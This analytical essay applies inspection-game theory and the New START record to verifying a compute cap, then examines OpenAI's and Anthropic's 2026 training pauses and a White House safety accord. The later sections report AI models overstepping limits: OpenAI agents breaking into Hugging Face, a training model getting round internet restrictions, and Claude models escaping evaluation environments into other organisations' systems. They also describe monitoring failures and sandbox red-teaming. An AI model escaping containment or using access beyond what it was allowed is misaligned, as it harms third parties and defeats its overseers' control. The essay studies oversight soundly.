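A doesn't know when any hidden run began. If the fifth cluster has had no log for all 100 days of B's declared run, a hidden run there could already be 45 days from the cap. The MIRI draft's clarification and challenge-inspection steps would fit into that time unless the Executive Council was slow to decide, but the Vienna Convention's three-month notice would not.

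Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe two ways to value fast detection. An inspector can try to detect a violation as soon as possible after it starts, or try to detect it before a critical deadline. Both matter for the cap, because each week brings a forbidden run closer to completion, and the deadline is the day B can copy the finished model.

A can save time by settling its response in advance. If its cabinet needs six weeks to agree on a response, it will have used nearly all of the 45 days. Daley wants AI agreements to include a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. The parties would define a significant breach and its consequences before anyone was accused of one.

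### What would deter B?

The 20% threshold applies to a violation that may already have happened. A would rather prevent violations, and prevention depends on what B expects to gain and lose by committing one.

Suppose B gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 15 if A catches it. If the chance of detection is d, B's expected gain from cheating is 10 × (1 − d) − 15 × d, or 10 − 25d. A needs a better than 40% chance of catching B to make this negative.

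Iklé's doubt about restorative measures follows from the same arithmetic. If A only restores the previous situation, B loses nothing by being caught, and only certain detection would remove B's temptation to cheat. Reluctance to respond has a similar effect. If A detects 70% of violations but acts on only half of those, B faces a penalty 35% of the time and still does better by cheating.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they reduce the reward for complying. If A wrongly imposed the same loss of 15 on an honest B 10% of the time, the required chance of detection would rise from 40% to 46%.

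Inspections can also make cheating less valuable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes both effects in its framework. For example, B might train on a smaller hidden cluster for fear of an inspection. If that cut B's gain from 10 to 5, a detection chance of 25% would be enough to deter it.

### Why some cheating can persist

These calculations assume a fixed chance of detection, but A chooses how often to inspect, and its choice depends on how often it expects B to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats it as a statistical test extended to cases where the inspected party chooses strategically whether to break the rules.

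Suppose an inspection costs A 0.2 and always finds a violation in time to prevent the loss of 4. If B never cheated, A would save money by not inspecting, and B would then start to cheat. If A always inspected, B would stop cheating, and A would be wasting its money. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably. A inspects 40% of the time, which leaves B indifferent between cheating and complying. B cheats 5% of the time, which leaves A indifferent between inspecting and risking a 5% chance of losing 4.

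If B's loss when caught doubled to 30 in this game, A would need to inspect only 25% of the time, but B would still cheat 5% of the time because that rate depends on A's costs. Lowering the cost of an inspection to 0.1 would reduce B's cheating to 2.5% of the time.

A can do better by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If A commits to inspecting 42% of the time, B does better by always complying. A's expected loss is then 0.084, compared with 0.2 in the original game. This works only if B believes A will keep inspecting at that rate even though the inspections never find anything. A fixed annual quota in the treaty would help, as would a random draw run by an outside body.

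An inspector with a limited budget also has to decide when to use it. Von Stengel (2014) extends a classic game in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In a simple version, A has one inspection for two periods and B can cheat once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if A inspects in the same period. If B can see whether A has inspected, A should inspect in the first period only one time in three. B can cheat safely once A has used its inspection, so part of the inspection's value comes from holding it in reserve. Even when A follows this strategy, B can gain a third of a point on average.

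If B cannot see the inspection, A can inspect in either period with equal probability, and B then expects to gain nothing by cheating. This is an argument for using remote sensors whose sampling times B cannot observe, even if the sensors are no more accurate than visiting inspectors.

The model assumes that both sides know the payoffs and calculate perfectly, and some governments would comply even if they could cheat safely, so B's 5% rate is not a forecast. But the model explains why A shouldn't treat one discovered violation as proof that inspections have failed, since there may be no affordable inspection rate that stops violations altogether.

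### Cooperation when observations are unreliable

A and B also expect to deal with each other again, so A can make its future cooperation depend on what B does now. But A will sometimes see a violation where there was none.

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model of a cartel with this problem. Each firm promises to restrict its output but can see only the market price, which falls if a rival cheats and also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they compete freely for a fixed period and then return to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this and punish anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored a low price.

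For the cap, this means A might be right to penalize B even if it thinks B is probably innocent, as long as both sides accepted the rule beforehand and the penalty is temporary. That is uncomfortable, and it conflicts with the 20% threshold, which is based only on the case at hand. A response can be too harsh for the evidence against B and still be worthwhile because of its effect on what B does next year.

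George Downs and David Rocke applied related reasoning to trade agreements in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). A government may come under sudden pressure at home to break an agreement, and other governments cannot observe how strong that pressure is. Penalties should therefore be high enough to prevent routine cheating but low enough that a government in real difficulty can break the rule, accept the penalty and then comply again. Ending an agreement at the first breach would deter more violations, but it would also destroy agreements that both sides still wanted.

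Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people behave under this kind of uncertainty. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated game in pairs. In each round a player could cooperate, paying 2 units to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect, which meant paying nothing and giving nothing. The benefit was 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round the pair had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, and in most sessions the computer reversed one chosen move in eight. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was intended.

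With a benefit of 3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, and players cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49 to 61% of the time, and kept cooperating about two thirds of the time after a partner's first defection. Many told the researchers that they had attributed the first defection to error. When the benefit was 8 and there were no errors, players kept cooperating after a first defection only 42% of the time.

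The table shows what some strategies would earn on average against the mix of strategies people actually used, according to simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues.

| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Defect forever after any defection | 3.0 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 2.4 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

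When cooperation was valuable, permanent punishment after one defection lost a large share of the possible earnings, about a fifth at a benefit of 8. Waiting for a second defection earned only slightly more than copying the partner's last move. A strategy that waited for three bad rounds in a row and then never forgave earned 29.2, so waiting longer before punishing can largely make up for never forgiving, at least in games that last about eight rounds. When cooperation was worth little, this strategy did worst of the four.

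Fewer errors also helped. With a benefit of 8, halving the error rate from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16 raised cooperation from 59% to 82%, about as high as with no errors. For A and B, this suggests that halving the rate of mistaken findings could help the agreement more than a more sophisticated rule for responding to them.

FORRT's atlas of repeated studies lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, from 2016. The weakness of patient strategies for diplomacy is that they can be exploited. In the simulations, a player who defected in the first round and then behaved patiently would have earned 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy at a benefit of 8, and 0.9% more at a benefit of 5. Almost nobody tried this, but B has professional staff and years to look for such openings, so A should expect B to find them.

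### When one violation could be enough

Players in the experiment could be patient because they lost only a few units to one defection and had the same choices again in the next round. A violation of the cap might give B a lead that A could never close. A would then have no later rounds in which to punish B, or B would be strong enough to withstand the punishment.

Under the earlier formulas, if A lost 99 instead of 4 from an unanswered violation, it should penalise B whenever the probability of evasion exceeded 1%. A's estimate was 10% before it had any evidence, so it would have to penalise B from the first day. If B's gain rose from 10 to 100, A would need to detect 87% of violations instead of 40%. No agreement could work for long under those conditions. Daley argues that both sides have reason to accept monitoring while neither expects a small lead to last, but that a state that expects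 its lead to become decisive has little reason to warn its rival.

B probably could not gain such a lead just by doing larger training runs on its declared hardware. If training methods improve by a factor of three a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would put B about a year ahead of a state that kept to the cap. A run at a hundred times the cap would put B more than four years ahead, but its five clusters would need almost eight years to finish it. A lasting lead would have to come from hidden hardware, or from a model that speeds up AI research enough for a one-year lead to grow. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, and it is the main reason not to apply the experiment's lessons directly to AI.

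A can still be patient about a late register or a badly worded report, which does little harm if A can see what every large cluster is doing. Patience is riskier with an unobserved cluster, because it may be used for training each week that A waits. The most successful strategies in the experiment excused a first lapse. A could reasonably do the same for paperwork, but if the lapse concerned the fifth cluster, excusing it could use up A's whole 45 days.

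### Suspension, penalties, shutdown and withdrawal

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, lists responses to a violation ranging from inaction and renegotiation to sanctions and military action. Four of the responses open to A lie between these extremes.

Under reciprocal suspension, A would stop supplying the logs for one of its own clusters until B supplied the missing one. This puts little burden on A, is easy to reverse and is hard for B to call disproportionate. But it does nothing to stop a forbidden run, and it leaves both sides knowing less. If B withheld the log to protect military work, it might even be content with the exchange.

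A partial penalty is a reduced version of the full one, or the full one imposed with some probability. For example, A might suspend B's access to part of A's market for a month. A partial penalty suits cases where A is fairly sure but not certain, although if the penalty is too light, B may accept it and keep breaking the rule.

A precautionary shutdown would give A more time to investigate, which is what it lacks most. Baker and colleagues reserve this option for extreme cases, in which the inspecting party could demand that the other side shut down some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A shutdown assures A that no violation is continuing on the clusters B has declared, but it does nothing about a hidden sixth cluster, and it can be very expensive for B. A could reduce the damage of a false alarm by demanding that B shut down only the fifth cluster, setting an end date and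 promising compensation if the investigation clears B.

If the monitoring hardware could also switch off B's chips, the shutdown would be quick, but A could also use the hardware to damage B's economy. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with devices that both verify and enforce, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Withdrawal frees A from the cap, but it also frees B and ends whatever access A still has. It helps only if A can use its freedom faster than B can. If A would lose 6 by withdrawing wrongly and avoid losing 4 by withdrawing justifiably, it should withdraw only when the probability that withdrawal is justified exceeds 60%, so even the refused power meter would not be enough evidence.

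Sanctions usually need other countries to join, and those countries may not want to. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's. Allies had also come to doubt American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons. He adds that some governments must find it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Under a compute cap, a country without large clusters of its own could easily take the same attitude to B's missing log.

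### New START after Russia's suspension

The New START treaty of 2010 shows the uses and limits of reciprocal suspension. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two also exchanged data every six months and notified each other when they moved or changed treaty-limited weapons.

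The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. Russia then postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation on both points. The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit, but said it could no longer verify that Russia was complying with the limit.

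On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and blamed American support for Ukraine. The Russian foreign ministry said the country would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would still give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia was openly withholding the proof while claiming to observe the limits, much as B would be if it announced that it was withholding the fifth log but respecting the cap.

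The United States responded in steps. In March 2023 it withheld its own six-monthly data, but in May it published its total of 1,419 deployed warheads and invited Russia to do the same. In June it announced that it had also stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and that it would no longer share flight-test data. It informed Moscow beforehand, described the measures as reversible and stayed within the limits.

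The countermeasures did not bring Russia back to inspections or data exchange. A supporter could reply that they were never likely to, since Moscow's complaint was about Ukraine, and that Washington avoided giving Russia an excuse to abandon the limits. Nobody can test whether that kept Russia near the limits, because it may have stayed there for other reasons, such as the cost of deploying more warheads.

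Russia seems to have stayed near the limits. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department's January 2025 report to Congress judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number for parts of 2024, but expressed high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above it. A party that close to a limit could cross it by returning a single missile to service, so a small excess was weak evidence of a plan to break out. But the warheads inside a missile are much harder to count by satellite than silos and submarines, so the estimate was bound to get worse the longer inspections were suspended.

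In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington did not formally accept, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

Washington could tolerate three years of unverified limits because loading enough extra warheads to matter would have been slow, at least partly visible, and unlikely to leave either side unable to retaliate. A does not have that safety margin. If B stopped all its logs and promised to respect the cap, relying on that promise for more than 29 days would be dangerous for A. Reciprocal suspension would suit A only if some other check on B's clusters, such as the power meter, kept working.

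### Small violations that add up

B can also exploit a threshold for action by staying below it. If A ignores every incident with a less than 20% probability of evasion, B can arrange a series of incidents that each look about 15% likely to be evasion. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for this tactic of using several ambiguous violations to carry out a significant one.

A running count of incidents may work better than judging each one alone. Suppose an honest B has an ambiguous incident, such as an unexplained gap in a log, in 5% of months, while a B that regularly cheats has one in 40% of months. A single incident would be a poor reason for a penalty. But if A penalises B only after three incidents in twelve months, it will wrongly penalise an honest B in about 2% of years and catch a cheating B in about 92%.

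This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, so if one security review delays five logs, A should count one incident. B might also learn to stop at two incidents a year. A should therefore respond to the first two with questions and extra inspections, and should use a rolling twelve-month period so that the count does not reset every January.

A should also add up the missing cluster-days, not only the incidents, because longer gaps allow more training. Three gaps of an hour are harmless, since the fifth cluster would complete less than a thousandth of a run at the cap in that time. Three gaps of fifteen days would be enough for almost a third of a run, and B could save the unfinished model after each gap and continue training it in the next. A should therefore act before the total approaches 145 cluster-days.

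## Two cases from 2026: the laboratories' training pauses and the White House accord

State A had logs from four of State B's clusters. Outsiders had less information in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Most of the evidence about the pauses comes from the companies themselves, and the first deadlines under the accord fall on 31 December. State A's method still works for both cases, and it starts with what each company had promised.

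### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its training. It cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

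OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, as something it had already done. The technology site tbreak, citing the BBC, wrote that the company "is pausing" this training, which makes it sound like a commitment. Anyone who counted two weeks from 18 August to see whether OpenAI complied would have been checking a promise it had not made.

OpenAI put the largest run on hold because it wanted to assess how its models behaved, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. Outsiders could not judge when it had met those conditions, because the announcement did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

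The Preparedness Framework is firmer because it requires OpenAI to halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and to keep safeguards in place during development. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, but others were running because they met new security requirements.

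If Astra counted as Critical, OpenAI's conduct fell short of a halt, though the company could argue that specifying the new requirements had ended its duty to halt. It might also have complied fully with the duty to work behind safeguards. If both duties begin only once OpenAI confirms that a model is Critical, the company did more than it had to. The verdict on the same conduct therefore depends on the word "may".

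### The wider pause in September

OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (simulated attacks on its own systems).

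Press reports disagree about the date of the incident. A syndicated report carried by NDTV gives 2 September, while Business Standard, quoting OpenAI's own incident report, gives 20 September, as does InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The later date is almost certainly right. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The 2 September date is probably a misprint for 20 September, since a pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

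The error would make the pause look almost three times as long. Even 11 days may slightly overstate its length, since OpenAI decided on the wider pause some time after it stopped the first run.

OpenAI says it met both conditions. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and then resumed training. It also went beyond the conditions by abandoning the model that had got online and by replacing the live internet with a stored copy of web pages in its frontier training.

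OpenAI may have missed a different standard that it set in August. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. According to Business Standard, OpenAI explained that there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

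If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI overran its limit by about two hours. If the system gave it a lower priority, staff broke no rule, but that classification would be hard to defend, because the company's safety argument for the run assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Either way, confusion over a month-old procedure looks more like limited capacity than evasion. OpenAI itself also reported the delay, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to hide a breach.

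OpenAI was less open about the end of the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart promptly, so the delay broke no commitment. But a delay that long could be dangerous in a pause between rivals. In the invented case, B's five clusters could complete about three quarters of a run at the cap in 22 days.

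### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed the August pause from its data centres' power use, because customers were still using its products and smaller training runs continued. Employees would have known if the announcement was false, and word might well have leaked, but that is weak assurance about details such as which runs OpenAI classed as meant for release.

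The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

The missing verification doesn't mean the fixes failed. The review was also separate from OpenAI's red-teaming during the September pause, so it doesn't show whether the company met its conditions for resuming. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of both sets of repairs, because neither has been independently confirmed.

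### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models train) for several weeks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained no commitment to pause since the February rewrite, so it would be odd to fault the company for pausing only part of its training.

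It was sensible for Anthropic to stop the evaluations. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic stopped this kind of work and continued much of the rest.

In October it also began to limit its newest models' access to the open internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction, according to InfoCom. The timing suggests that both rivals had found a real technical problem, but they were also under the same public pressure, which could also explain it.

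### The price of stopping

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. Experts told Fortune that the computation used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not include the cost of the pause.

A two-week pause in reinforcement learning also delays progress by less than two weeks. In a September post, OpenAI describes AI research as a series of steps in which researchers design improvements, write tests, build the infrastructure to try ideas at scale and put the successful ones into a core training run. Much of this work can continue during a pause and be ready when training restarts, so part of the pause's cost was, in Quek's terms, reducible.

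The new monitoring is closer to an installment cost, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. The company puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computation it monitors, which is much less than 20% of its total computation. The figure is a weak signal until an outsider can confirm it, since a company that skimped on monitoring could publish the same number.

Giving up the September model meant losing the investment already made in it, possibly the largest single loss of this kind, but outsiders don't know how far its training had got. The burden of offline training is also hard to estimate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that a company acting alone would gain enough safety to justify the burden, InfoCom reports. OpenAI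 chose a less demanding restriction, keeping its models off the live internet but giving them an offline copy to work with. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company also said live access was unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. If so, OpenAI gave up less than Adler feared, and the restriction is weaker evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices.

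### Safety, security or reputation?

The companies may have paused training out of concern about how their models behave, to repair systems that could not contain the models, or to look responsible.

A security motive fits most of the record. Both companies stopped work after models had reached systems that should have been closed to them, and much of the work they stopped could have caused another breach. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, OpenAI paused the frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its conditions in September covered the gap and the red-teaming, but did not require evidence that its models had become less inclined to look for a way out.

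Concern about the models' behaviour probably played some part, at least at OpenAI. The company paused its largest run in August partly to gather evidence of alignment. In September it abandoned the model that had got online, even though its reward system had already correctly penalised the model for doing so. If OpenAI had been concerned only about network security, it could have fixed the flaw and carried on training the same model.

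Reputation is hard to separate from the other two, because a company that wants to look responsible after a break-in will also fix its network. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* presented the August pause to policy readers in the same week as the main announcement. In September OpenAI's president signed the White House accord while the company's frontier training was stopped, and training restarted two days later. The timing looks convenient, though the red-teaming could have finished that week anyway. OpenAI also volunteered that its staff took two and a half hours to stop a run, which a company concerned only with its image would probably not have done.

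Security is therefore the best single explanation for the pauses, with some concern about alignment at OpenAI and an unknown amount of reputation management at both companies. The pauses are fair evidence that each company will interrupt valuable work for days or weeks after a serious breach. They are very weak evidence that either would stop for months, stop before anything had gone wrong, or stay stopped while a rival pulled ahead, because neither company faced those choices. The record also does not justify accusing OpenAI of faking the September pause. It contains no sign of forbidden training, though it also lacks independent proof that there was none.

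If a laboratory paused training after a worrying internal result, and no break-in could explain the pause, that would be much better evidence that it was concerned about the models. Outsiders cannot arrange that test, but OpenAI has given them others.

On 28 September, while training was still stopped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It resumed training on 1 October. Press accounts of the restart describe repairs and red-teaming but mention no such documentation. OpenAI broke no promise, since it was still drafting a framework and called full safety cases an aspiration. It could still say whether the restarted runs had the documentation it had just recommended. The newness of the idea will be a weaker excuse for later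 runs.

The return of internet access will be another test. OpenAI will train offline until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it has not explained what those improvements would be. If OpenAI publishes its criteria before restoring access, outsiders can check whether it met them. Criteria published on the day access returns would be nearly useless for that purpose.

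The easiest test is for OpenAI to let METR and Redwood verify the fixes. They already know about the weaknesses, so this would reveal few new secrets. As with the power meter that A offered B, a refusal would be hard to explain innocently.

### What six companies signed on 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on training. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

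- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into technical systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

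The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. It creates no legal requirement and contains no penalty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor chooses a single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

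We can infer almost nothing about a company's intent from its signature. Companies would have signed whether they meant to carry out all four layers or to do as little as possible, because refusing an invitation from the president would have been more awkward than accepting. A company might also have hoped that a voluntary accord would weaken the case for a law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles. The accord itself says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

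For its first two months the accord had no deadlines either, so no signatory could miss one. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives, and the White House announced deadlines. The table lists the milestones reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, alongside the questions they leave open.

| Layer | Milestone | Open question |
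|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Who decides what the minimum is? |
| Internal team | Form one by 31 December | Does an existing safety team count? |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December "to monitor model safety" | What must the auditor be able to see? |
| Board committee | "Will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance | Is a missed meeting a shortfall? |

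The wording varies in strength. The companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. A company whose committee first meets in March would miss a target without clearly breaking its word.

Between September and December, the auditor's job also changed from assessing whether a company's controls worked to monitoring model safety, which could be a larger task or just a vaguer one. The September text also allowed for an "evaluator," but the reported December milestone mentions only an auditor, so OpenAI might have to explain whether the assessors in its pilot qualify.

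The standards and the board review are both due by 31 January. A committee could therefore meet its target by reviewing compliance in the middle of the month, even if the company had not finished writing the standards and there was very little to review.

The September reports list xAI among the parties, but the December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Whoever keeps the record should establish which company's board has to form the committee.

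### Delay, token compliance and full compliance

None of the dates had passed when the news of the milestones appeared on 4 December, so observers could not yet conclude from the accord whether a signatory was acting in good faith. They could already write down what good-faith and bad-faith conduct would look like, as A should before a test.

| | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
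| Delay | No auditor yet, but the company explains the obstacle and gives a new date | Draft standards and a scheduled board meeting |
| Token compliance | A new name for an existing team, an auditor with a narrow brief, and a process in general terms | Standards that describe current practice, and one short meeting |
| Full compliance | A team that can get problems fixed, an independent auditor who can test the controls, and a process for each area of risk | Standards that a model could fail, and a committee that reviews the auditor's findings and follows up the repairs |

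A company could fit different rows for different layers. Its silence would not show which row it belongs in, because the announcement of a process is the only milestone that has to be public. A company could form the team, hire the auditor and hold the board meeting without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they scored the 2023 commitments. A signatory that has announced no process by 1 January has missed an obligation, but if it has not named an auditor, outsiders should ask before they conclude anything.

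The milestones are also easier for some companies than for others. Crowell & Moring notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so they may need only a memo to meet that milestone. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working in the autumn, and Google and Meta had taken part in METR's pilot earlier in the year. Bringing in an auditor would therefore probably be more significant at Nvidia or SpaceX. Even there, it might not be a response to the accord, since Illinois has also begun to require safety audits.

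Meeting the first deadline could be misleading too. The companies had 28 days between the meeting and that deadline. METR began its work inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, but the two had already worked together for a long time, and OpenAI took about two months to announce its first assessors. A company that started looking for an auditor on 3 December and had one by New Year's Eve would probably have signed a contract for a limited audit. One that started in September, when it signed the accord, would have had three months, which would make its punctuality much more credible.

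Some reasons for delay would be legitimate. Experienced evaluators are probably scarce, and METR is already working at two of the six companies. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, so lawyers may also advise caution about common standards. But the suits would not explain a company's failure to write its own standards or hire an auditor, since neither requires its rivals' agreement.

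As an illustration, suppose an observer starts out thinking a signatory is equally likely to be serious or to want only the credit. If a serious company would name an auditor by the deadline with probability 0.9, and one that wants only the credit would do so with probability 0.8, naming one would raise the estimated chance that the company is serious from 50% to just 53%. If a serious company would publish the terms of the auditor's access with probability 0.6, and the other kind with probability 0.2, publishing them would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%, and not publishing them would lower it to 33%.

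New laws in California create a process for validating AI auditors, which may eventually help outsiders judge who is qualified. Until then, the terms of access matter more than the auditor's reputation. A lesser-known evaluator who can test the controls during training offers more assurance than a respected one who can see only one finished model.

The first official assessment of the accord may come soon. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February, the day after the second set of deadlines. The companies will want something to show by then, and so will the task force, which arranged the milestones and has little reason to announce that they failed. If the report covers the accord, a list of auditors and committees would mostly show that the signatories can meet an easy deadline. The task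 force could do better by asking each board committee for one problem the auditor found and the date the company fixed it.
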